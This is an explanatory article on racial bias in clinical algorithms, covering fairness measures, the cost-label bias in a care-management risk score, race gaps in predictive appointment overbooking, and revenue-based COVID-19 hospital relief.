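# Racial bias in health care algorithms and the case for open science in medical AI

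## What health care algorithms decide and how racial bias is measured

A clinical algorithm is any fixed procedure, from a printed formula to a language model, that turns patient data into an estimate or recommendation for use in care. Hospitals, insurers and public bodies use them to judge how ill people are, to choose who gets extra help when there isn't enough for everyone, and to advise on treatment. An algorithm is racially biased when it serves patients of one race worse than equally ill patients of another. Most documented cases come from the United States and concern Black patients, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to other countries and groups.

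Many health care algorithms are very simple. In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) count even the age at which women start having mammograms as an algorithm, because simple rules can be biased too. Other algorithms are printed formulas that do arithmetic on a few measurements. In Danish maternity care, the Hadlock formula estimates a fetus's weight from ultrasound measurements of the head, abdomen and thigh bone, and staff compare the estimate with a Scandinavian growth curve. A risk score is a number used to rank patients by the predicted chance or size of some outcome. SCORE2, a European example, estimates a person's chance of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years.

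Image models analyze pictures. For example, Google's Automated Retinal Disease Assessment checks eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Language models produce text in reply to text. They may be the most familiar kind, since a patient who leaves a ten-minute appointment with questions can ask a chatbot at home.

### The parts of a clinical algorithm

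*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the chance that a feverish child aged 2 to 23 months has a urinary tract infection. The calculator has the parts that nearly all of these tools share. Children that young cannot produce a urine sample on demand, so a doctor has to decide whether to collect one with a catheter, which is uncomfortable.

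- The patients in the data are the children whose health records the developers used to build the tool.
- The inputs are the facts that the doctor enters. The 2018 version had five: age, sex (together with circumcision), whether the child was Black, whether the fever exceeded 39°C, and whether something else could explain it.
- The label is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict, here a urinary tract infection.
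- The model is the rule that links inputs to label. UTICalc uses logistic regression, an equation that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.
- The cut-off is the point at which a number becomes advice. At a probability of 2% or more, UTICalc recommends the catheter.
- The person who acts is the doctor, who may or may not follow the recommendation.

At a 2% cut-off, the 2018 version caught about 95% of infections but also recommended a catheter for roughly 65% of the children who had none. Whoever chose that cut-off judged a missed infection to be bad enough to justify that many unnecessary procedures, which is a value judgment that data alone could not settle.

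Bias can enter an algorithm through data that include few patients from some group, or through an instrument that gives wrong readings more often for dark skin than for light. It can also enter when the label is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. For example, a care-management algorithm predicted what patients would cost instead of how ill they were.

### What "race" means in a health record

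Race in these data is a category selected on a form. The US Office of Management and Budget sets the categories that federal agencies and recipients of federal funds must use. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025) report in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* that the 2024 revision describes the categories as "sociopolitical constructs" and states that they are not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically.

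Self-reported race is loosely connected to ancestry. Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025), in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, analysed 230,016 genomes from a US research programme that aims to enrol a million people. Differences within racial and ethnic groups accounted for 93.4% of the genetic variance. Participants who called themselves Black had on average 83% African and 14% European ancestry, but 483 had at least half European ancestry, and the average African share ranged from about 77% in California to 86% in South Carolina. The category therefore tracks ancestry across a large population, but a doctor learns little from it about an individual patient's genes. *Insights from the Biorepository and Integrative Genomics pediatric resource*, a study of a children's biobank, found relatives as close as half-siblings who reported different races.

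Patients usually state their own race, but clerks have sometimes guessed it from a surname or a face, and the records contain many errors. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison with self-reported race in which health records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 98.8% of patients who were not Black. If one patient in ten is Black, those rates imply that about 13% of the patients recorded as Black are not Black. Such errors mix the groups, which usually makes a real gap between them look smaller than it is.

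Children's records have the same problem. In a survey of 4,333 parents, reported in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, the record had the wrong race for as many as one child in five at one health system and one in nine at two others, even under the most lenient matching with parents' answers. Race data can also be missing. A New York City health system cited by Tsalidis and colleagues had no race or ethnicity on file for 57.9% of its 2.5 million patients.

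Chakradeo and colleagues point out that Denmark, by contrast, prohibits or tightly restricts the collection of such data. This spares patients one kind of risk but makes a racial gap in an algorithm's performance very hard to find. It is probably one reason so much of the evidence is American.

### Three measures of bias

Researchers have proposed many statistical definitions of fairness, and three of them do most of the work in the study of clinical algorithms.

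Calibration across groups means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, write the condition as

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where R is the score, Y is the outcome and E[ ] stands for the average. If the equation holds, a score of 30% means the same thing for a Black patient as for a White one. A diabetes score derived from the Framingham Offspring Study, which had mostly White participants, fails the test: Chakradeo and colleagues report that it put the risk too low for Black people and too high for White people. Everything depends on what Y is, since a score can match one outcome perfectly across races and miss another.

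Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom an algorithm flags. If sensitivity differs between two groups, the algorithm misses a larger share of ill patients in one group than in the other, which is the obvious worry with a screening test.

The share of places received is the percentage of people selected for a scarce service who belong to a given group. It has to be compared with another figure, such as the group's share of all patients or its share of ill patients. These two figures can be very different, so the choice between them can change the result.

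An algorithm can pass one of these tests and fail another on the same patients. Suppose a score rates the patients in two groups of 1,000 as high or low. In both groups, 40% of high scorers and 5% of low scorers are ill. A programme gives its 600 places to the high scorers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 500 | 100 |
| Ill among high scorers | 200 | 40 |
| Low scorers | 500 | 900 |
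| Ill among low scorers | 25 | 45 |
| All ill patients | 225 | 85 |
| Sensitivity | 200 of 225 (89%) | 40 of 85 (47%) |
| Share of the 600 places | 83% | 17% |

The score is perfectly calibrated across the groups, but it misses more than half of the ill people in group B and only one in nine of those in group A. Group B has 27% of the ill patients and gets 17% of the places.

### Why the measures conflict

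Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if two groups have equal rates of illness or the score predicts perfectly. The score must be calibrated in each group, ill patients must have the same average score in both groups, and well patients must too. When illness rates differ, better engineering therefore cannot satisfy all three conditions unless it makes the score's predictions perfect.

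The core of the argument is short. Let p be the proportion of a group who are ill, x the average score of its ill members and y the average score of its well members. Calibration forces the average score of the whole group to equal p, so

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x).

If x and y are the same in both groups, then p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). In the example above, 22.5% of group A and 8.5% of group B are ill, so x and y can't both be the same in the two groups. Ill people have an average score of 36% in group A and 21% in group B. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgment, and an approximate version holds when the conditions are only nearly met.

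A hospital could close the gap in sensitivity by flagging more of group B or fewer of group A. To raise group B to 89%, it would have to flag about 711 of the group's 900 low scorers, each with a 5% chance of illness, without flagging group A's low scorers, who have the same 5% chance. To lower group A to 47%, it would have to turn away about 235 people who each have a 40% chance of being ill. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) raise this objection to equal error rates as a goal in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They argue that when the spread of risk differs between groups, an accurate score will produce different error rates, and forcing the rates together means treating people at the same risk differently. They generally prefer using the best available estimate of each person's risk and one cut-off for everybody.

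That seems right, but calibration alone is a weak guarantee, as Corbett-Davies and Goel also show. In their example, a bank judges applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. Its scores can be calibrated and still shut out creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. The same can happen with the table above. If the developers left out whatever input separates high from low scorers in group B and gave all 1,000 members the group average of 8.5%, the score would still be accurate on average, since 85 of them are ill. But with a cut-off of 10%, nobody in group B would get a place, including the 100 people whose actual risk is 40%.

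A gap in sensitivity can be an unavoidable result of different illness rates or a sign that something is wrong. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even a model that makes the best possible use of its inputs, trained on unlimited representative data, will generally perform unequally across groups with different illness rates. They suggest reweighting the patients before comparing groups. If group B had group A's mix of 500 high and 500 low scorers, its sensitivity would also be 89%, so here the difference in mix explains the whole gap.

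The authors acknowledge that a badly built model can pass this check and that the analysis assumes the data record the outcome without bias. In medicine, that assumption is often in doubt. If doctors underdiagnose illness in group B, the 8.5% is a product of unequal care and the calculation starts from the wrong numbers.

None of the three measures tracks what happens to patients after selection. Anderson and colleagues tried to do that by comparing the 2018 version of UTICalc with a later one that replaced race with two other inputs. The gap in sensitivity narrowed, and of 112 Black children, 27 went from no catheter to a catheter while 7 went the other way. But the expected value of the outcomes, calculated with a decision tree, barely changed, and the change in the gap between Black and other children could have been due to chance. I would not rely heavily on this result.

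The sample is small. The study also values each outcome by what an insurer or patient might pay for it, so a child's pain or a parent's worry counts only to the extent that it adds to a bill.

The most important measure depends on what the tool is for. The review *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* treats the choice as a matter of policy, because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening. For a screening test, sensitivity is the natural starting point. For a programme with a fixed number of places, it makes more sense to check first whether people with the same score are equally ill, and then who gets the places. Outsiders often cannot check either. The same review cites an audit of 20 studies in which fewer than a quarter reported any fairness measure.

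### Open science and access for outsiders

Open science is the practice of sharing data, code, methods and results on terms that let other people check and reuse them. *Addressing bias in big data and AI for health care* (Norori, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which calls for open science in medical AI, uses the term more broadly. There it also covers opening research to groups that science has tended to leave out, including patients.

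The data researchers can access determine which measures of bias they can calculate. With a list of the people selected and their race, they can work out each racial group's share of places. Sensitivity also requires diagnoses for the people the algorithm passed over, and calibration requires each patient's score, later outcome and race. These data can only show that a gap exists. To find the cause, researchers need to know the model's inputs, its label and how the developers trained it.

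Obermeyer and colleagues observe that the most widely used health care algorithms are typically proprietary, so independent researchers have to study them from the outside. These researchers often rely on audits that can document a disparity but leave them guessing at its mechanism. The Obermeyer study was an exception because the team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the health records of the patients it ranked.

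## The care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

High-risk care management is a service for people with several serious illnesses. Specially trained nurses coordinate their care, and clinics keep extra primary-care appointments for them, to try to deal with problems before they become emergencies. Hospitals can't afford to offer this to everyone, so many use commercial software to rank their patients. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such product at a large academic hospital. Their paper does not name it, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

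### How the hospital chose patients

The study covers 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and gave no other race or ethnicity. It uses about 100,000 patient-years of data from 2013 to 2015, where a patient-year is one person's records for one calendar year. All the patients were insured, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the US federal programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

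All of these patients were covered by risk-based contracts, in which an insurer passes some of the financial risk for the cost and quality of care to the hospital. The hospital can lose money when its patients need more care than expected, so it has a reason to look for patients whose care is likely to be expensive.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data for each patient: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The maker deliberately left race out. The algorithm was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

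The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received information from the patients' records and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

### Same cost, different illness

The score is well calibrated across the two groups when the outcome is cost, so checking the algorithm against its own label would have shown almost no problem. Black patients with the median score had costs of $5,147 in the following year, and White patients with that score had costs of $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

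The result is very different when the outcome is illness rather than cost. Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes, heart failure or kidney disease. At the 97th percentile of scores, above which patients were automatically identified for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8. Patients with the same score were treated as equally eligible, although the Black patients were typically sicker.

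A count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers estimated that these two gaps correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively, based on other trials and long-term studies rather than deaths in their own sample.

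The bias follows from a short chain of steps:

1. The model predicted next year's spending, and did so about equally well for both races.
2. Spending depends on how ill people are and also on how much care they get for a given illness.
3. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower on average.
4. A Black patient therefore usually had to be sicker than a White patient to cost the same.
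5. The score ranked patients by expected cost, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

Simple algebra makes the last two steps exact. Suppose that spending depended only on illness and race, and that White patients with H conditions cost a + b·H on average, while Black patients cost a + b·H − d. Here b is the cost of one more condition and d is the shortfall in spending on Black patients. If both groups have the same average cost at a given score, then

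a + b·H(White) = a + b·H(Black) − d, which rearranges to H(Black) − H(White) = d/b.

With a shortfall of $1,800 and a hypothetical cost of $2,000 per condition, Black patients would have 0.9 more conditions than White patients at every score. Real spending does not rise by a fixed amount with each condition, but the formula shows why better prediction would not have helped. A more accurate forecast of spending would not change the shortfall. In the words of the study, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

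Simple averages would have hidden the problem. Black patients cost more than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20. Their average score was also slightly higher. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients above the automatic cut-off, so an auditor comparing those shares might have concluded that the programme favoured them.

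### Why less money goes to Black patients

Part of the $1,801 gap exists because the two groups had different illnesses. When the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions, the gap fell to $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which replaces the work of failed kidneys. Much of the spending on emergency visits and dialysis is for illness that has already become severe, so the gap does not seem to be simply the result of frugal use of care.

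The study does not measure what causes the gap, but it reviews two broad explanations. One is poverty, which is more common among Black Americans. Even with insurance, poor people may live far from a clinic, lack transport, or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment.

The other is how the health system treats Black patients and how much they trust it. A trial in Oakland randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and more of them took up recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. Other research has found that doctors perceive Black patients differently, for example in their tolerance for pain. Some studies trace Black patients' lower trust to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

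A developer can stop using cost as the label without knowing which explanation matters most. But a new label changes only who gets a place in the programme and does not address why Black patients received less care beforehand.

### Three labels, three different lists of patients

This algorithm's fault is an example of label choice bias, which arises when the label differs from the outcome that matters, and differs more for one group than for another. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this bias is harder to detect than other forms of algorithmic bias. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* explains that it was hard to detect in this case because cost is reliable and well measured, so the model would have passed a conventional validity check.

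To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label and leaving race out of all three. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

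| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the selected group was nearly twice as high with the model that predicted chronic conditions as with the model that predicted cost. The researchers describe the models as performing similarly on the other measures, which slightly overstates the similarity, since the chronic-conditions model selected a group with about 40% more of those conditions than the cost model did. Still, someone choosing among the three models on overall accuracy would not have seen how differently they would treat Black patients.

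The 14.1% comes from a cost model that the researchers built for this experiment. The commercial algorithm, which its maker trained on national data, gave 17.7%. A fair comparison is between 14.1% and 26.7%, because those two models differ only in their labels.

Chronic conditions are a better label than cost, but they are still a proxy when the data come from diagnosis codes, because a person who rarely sees a doctor may have an unrecorded illness. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) tested this with diabetes by comparing a model trained on recorded diagnoses with one trained on a blood measurement. Each model selected 10% of the participants for testing. Among non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes, the share selected rose from 32% with the recorded label to 89% with the measured one, while the share among white participants with undiagnosed diabetes did not change.

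This gain required a lot of testing. The measured-label model selected 74% of the non-white participants without a diagnosis, compared with 26% for the other model. Only about 3% of those the measured-label model selected had diabetes by the blood test. The test may also explain part of the difference, since HbA1c can be higher in Black and South Asian people than in others with the same blood sugar. This could also affect the diabetes gap in the 2019 study, but not the blood pressure gap.

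Sometimes a developer has only cost data to train on. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that it can then help to give the model less information. Let Y be the outcome that matters, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs that the developer is sure to keep, and Z a doubtful input. Write Ŷ(X) for a prediction of the proxy from X alone and Ŷ(X,Z) for a prediction from both. If Z enters the prediction linearly, and if

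E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs, or the first is zero,

then

E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] < E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y)²],

provided that adding Z changes the prediction at all. In words, suppose that among patients who are alike on X, a higher Z goes with a higher proxy but not with a higher true outcome. Using Z then improves the forecast of the proxy and worsens the forecast of the thing people care about.

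Last year's spending could easily be such an input. If two people have the same diagnoses but one cost $10,000 last year and the other $4,000, the first will probably cost more next year as well. But the second may be just as ill and have spent less because appointments were hard to get. A developer can calculate how past spending relates to the proxy, but usually has to make assumptions about how it relates to true need.

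Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using the synthetic data that the 2019 team released. One model used all 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race, while the other used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic conditions the following year. The smaller model selected more of these high-need patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

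The experiment is good evidence that cost data can produce a less biased ranking, but weaker evidence about Impact Pro, which already excluded race. Because the experiment removed race and past spending together, it does not show how much each contributed.

### How much doctors corrected

Doctors could have made up for a biased score, since the hospital asked them to consider everyone above the 55th percentile. UnitedHealth made a similar argument in its statement on the study. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company called the cost model "just one of many data elements" for choosing patients and said the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

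Obermeyer and colleagues tested that argument using the hospital's enrolment records. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and they compared this group with the people four other rules would have picked for the same number of places.

| Rule for filling the places | Black share of enrolled patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
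| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Doctors' choices and the hospital's other procedures raised the Black share by less than one percentage point over random choice. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their statistical test gave a P value of 0.83, so the correction could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the Black share to 26.9% without any change to the scores.

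Some of the shortfall may not be the doctors' fault. Enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. The simulations leave out many such administrative and human factors. The result also comes from a single hospital, a point that industry analyst Cynthia Burghard raised with Fierce Healthcare. She asked whether the problem was the tool or how the hospital used it, and noted that good practice is to combine several sources of information.

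That objection is fair for the enrolment decisions but less persuasive for the score, because the algorithm's maker found the same bias in its own national data.

### Three figures that are easy to misread

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients above the automatic cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this figure with a simulation. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

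The 46.5% comes from a simulation, and a real algorithm probably could not achieve it. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was supposed to predict, which no hospital would know in advance. It also moved only Black patients up, leaving white patients below the cut-off however ill they were, so its result differs from a ranking by illness. The figure measures how far the score was from treating equally ill people alike. The 14.1% and 26.7% from the experiment with three labels are better evidence of the effect of a better label.

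The paper's abstract makes the mistake easy because it states that "remedying this disparity" would increase the share to 46.5%. Fierce Healthcare added to the confusion by reporting that the algorithm halves the number of Black patients who need extra care. The algorithm actually reduced the number it identified for that care.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated it on a separate dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and of cost. The excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction in this measure of bias.

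That is an impressive result for a change of label alone. However, the test used stored records and measured only the calibration of the score for health. The test does not show how many more Black patients would enrol in a programme, or whether they would be healthier afterwards. The new label also still included cost, which may be one reason some bias remained.

Accounts of the study often cite a figure of 200 million people a year. This is an industry estimate for all commercial risk-prediction tools of this kind in the United States, not the number of people Impact Pro scored or harmed. Impact Pro was one of the largest of these products, but the study covered fewer than 50,000 Black and White patients. The researchers expected similar bias in other tools because the approach is so common. That is a reasonable inference, but they tested only one tool.

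### Is cost a reasonable target?

UnitedHealth's main defence, quoted in the Star Tribune, was that the study confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The model did predict cost well, as the calibration figures confirm. But the study describes the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs, and hospitals were using it to decide who got extra care.

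Obermeyer and colleagues take the argument for predicting cost seriously. Care-management programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs plausibly have the most to gain. Predicting cost was also the industry standard. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

Cost is also a convenient proxy for health needs. Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that it summarizes those needs efficiently, is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* reports a talk in which he said that academic groups and parts of the federal government also use cost as a proxy.

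The paper responds that these programmes do not reduce every kind of cost. They mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on other things, such as primary care and help at home. If that is how a programme saves money, the sensible financial target is a patient's avoidable costs, or the conditions that lead to them.

Their experiment supports this reply better than they point out. The group chosen by the total-cost model accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, and the group chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 18.2%. A hospital that switched to the health label would have found almost as much preventable spending in a group with nearly twice the share of Black patients. The group chosen by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5%, and 21.0% of its patients were Black. Even a hospital that cared only about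 money would have had little reason to prefer the total-cost model if it wanted to prevent emergencies.

Neither side settled the harder question of whom to enrol. A programme does the most good when it enrols the people it would help most, who may not be the most expensive or the sickest. Someone with five stable conditions might gain less from a nurse's calls than someone with two that are getting out of control. The study acknowledges that finding the people who would benefit most requires estimating how much the programme would change each patient's outcome. Health systems avoid making these estimates by assuming that the people with the greatest needs benefit most.

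Obermeyer and colleagues make the same assumption. I think it is more plausible for illness than for total cost, because cost also depends on whether people could get care. But the experiment with three labels did not measure benefit, so it cannot confirm the assumption.

### What has happened since

On October 25, 2019, the heads of New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not," according to Fierce Healthcare.

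According to a 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum repeated the researchers' analysis, got the same results and worked with them on the correction, but still called their conclusion "misleading." Obermeyer was working with the company without pay. The 2019 paper describes an ongoing collaboration to build a better predictor from several measures of health, which the team hoped to include in a future version of the product. The published 84% figure comes from development, before any such release.

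In the June 2026 podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, from the US health policy research organisation KFF, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since the study.

Some newer tools have dropped cost. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes a model that predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. Its developers checked its calibration, or how closely predicted risk matched actual rates, by race and ethnicity. Because they trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without these events, which are much rarer in reality, it generally overstated risk. For hospital stays, they found slightly better calibration for African American and Hispanic patients than for white patients.

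This may still be a problem for a tool that ranks people. If the model exaggerates risk less for one group, members of that group with a high score go to hospital more often than others with the same score, so they should rank higher than they do. This is the same direction of error as in 2019, though the outcome here is hospital use, not illness. For emergency visits, the model ranked Asian American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients too low in the same way.

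Researchers have also made progress in spotting a bad label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a measure named AEquity on health care claims, using the same three candidate labels as the 2019 experiment. A racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the label that produced the least bias. A developer could run a check like this before building the full model, if the data already contain a better label than cost.

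## Appointment scheduling, relief funds and ventilator scores

Algorithms that ration resources usually combine a prediction about each patient, such as the chance of missing an appointment, with an allocation rule that turns the predictions into places, money or equipment. The predictions are biased if their errors differ in size or direction between racial groups. The allocation rule can be biased even when every prediction is right, if most of the burden of rationing falls on one group. Changing the label greatly reduced bias in the care-management score, but it can't fix a biased allocation rule.

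### Double-booking patients who may not come

Doctors sit idle when patients miss appointments, so clinics overbook. In predictive overbooking, a machine-learning model estimates each patient's chance of attending from data such as past attendance, postcode and employment status. A second program then picks the schedule that minimizes a weighted sum of the patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime.

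In *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) give an example with five patients and four half-hour appointment slots. Patients C, D and E are Black, and A and B are not.

| Slot | Patient | Predicted attendance | When the patient has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | High | Never |
| 9:30 | D and E | Low | One of them waits if both come |
| 10:00 | C | Low | If D and E both come |
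| 10:30 | B | High | Only if C, D and E all come |

This arrangement makes sense because double-booking the patients least likely to come causes the least delay on average. Suppose that D and E each have a 60% chance of coming and that A and B each have a 90% chance. If the clinic double-books D and E, both will come 36% of the time, compared with 81% for A and B. Whenever both come, the delay spreads to everyone after them.

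*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) examines a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than other patients to miss appointments. Under the standard scheduling method, Black patients waited about 30% longer. This gap could arise even if the model's predictions were accurate for every patient.

Shanklin and colleagues attribute the missed visits largely to poverty, since people on low incomes are more likely to arrive late or miss appointments, and Black Americans are more likely to have low incomes. The program uses the clinic's records of missed visits to predict attendance, and it gives bad slots to patients with low predicted attendance. Only the patients who do come experience the longer waits. Shanklin and colleagues warn that these waits may also discourage people from returning, which would lower their predicted attendance further.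 That is plausible, but the 30% figure measures only waiting time, so it is not evidence for this effect.

Samorani and colleagues compared several ways to close the gap. Two changed the prediction, and two kept it but changed what the scheduling program was set to minimise.

| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | About 30% | None (baseline) |
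| No individual predictions | None | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic inputs | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the waits of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the waits of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

Removing inputs such as postcode and employment left a racial gap in waiting times because past missed visits also correlate with race. The method that worked best changes one term in the quantity the scheduler minimises, replacing the waiting time of all patients with that of whichever racial group would wait longer. This favours Black patients only until the two groups wait equally long, because after that, shortening one group's waits by lengthening the other's makes the schedule score worse.

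Some clinics will object to a rule that uses race. Shanklin and colleagues reply that ignoring race preserves the disparity. In 2022 they thought US law was less likely to prohibit using race in scheduling than in diagnosis, though they said the legal position varies by use and jurisdiction. The rule that ignores race is a compromise, but it loses more efficiency and leaves about a quarter of the gap.

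The allocation rule was at fault here. In 2022, Shanklin and colleagues still described predictive overbooking as the state of the art. It is unclear how many clinics use it, or whether any have adopted the race-aware version.

### Hospital relief based on past revenue

In March 2020 the US Congress passed the CARES Act, which included $175 billion for hospitals and other health care providers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Department of Health and Human Services divided much of the money according to past revenue. It used revenue as a proxy for how much help a hospital needed and made no predictions.

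Revenue reflects how much treatment patients get as well as how ill they are. Suppose two hospitals each look after 1,000 equally ill patients, but one bills $10 million and the other bills $8 million because its patients get less treatment. A formula that pays 2% of revenue gives the first $200,000 and the second $160,000. *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports Sendhil Mullainathan's explanation that Black patients typically receive less treatment for a given diagnosis and so bring in less revenue. The same shortfall produced label choice bias in the care-management score.

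Mullainathan studied the relief payments with Pragya Kakani, Amitabh Chandra and Ziad Obermeyer in a 2020 research letter in the medical journal JAMA. According to KVIA's *Covid-19 relief fund allocation may shortchange Black communities, new research suggests*, their study covered 3,124 counties, where relief averaged $411 per resident. Counties with a disproportionately large Black population received $126 more per resident than the others, so comparing dollars alone would suggest that the formula favoured them.

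Among counties that received equal sums, however, the disproportionately Black counties had more COVID-19. BloombergQuint's *U.S. Covid Funding Flaw Shortchanges Hospitals in Black Communities* adds that their residents had more of the conditions that make the disease severe and that their hospitals were in worse financial shape. Kakani told the outlet, "You shouldn't need to be in worse health to get the same funding." The gap was widest among counties with high funding per resident.

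The researchers mostly estimated payments from the formula instead of using actual payments, and they modelled hospital allocations with 2015 cost reports. *Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (2021), a study of payments to 2,709 hospitals up to early February 2021, found mixed results, including meaningfully higher payments to hospitals in communities with a very high share of Black residents. The two findings are compatible, because a county can get more money than average and still get too little for its needs.

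The department defended its use of revenue by telling CNN, whose report KVIA carried, that it had delivered $62 billion in 40 days and that the alternatives would have taken much longer. Speed is a strong argument for using revenue in the first payments, when hospitals were losing income and needed cash at once, but a weaker one for continuing to rely on it after the first weeks.

The department also sent money directly to hospitals with many COVID-19 patients and to safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured people. *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* analyzed 555 hospitals and found that those receiving this targeted money got about $100,000 per bed in total, compared with $45,000 for those receiving only basic relief. BloombergQuint reports that grants to hard-hit areas partly explain why Black communities received more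 dollars. The department therefore had measures closer to need, and using them moved money towards hospitals that needed it.

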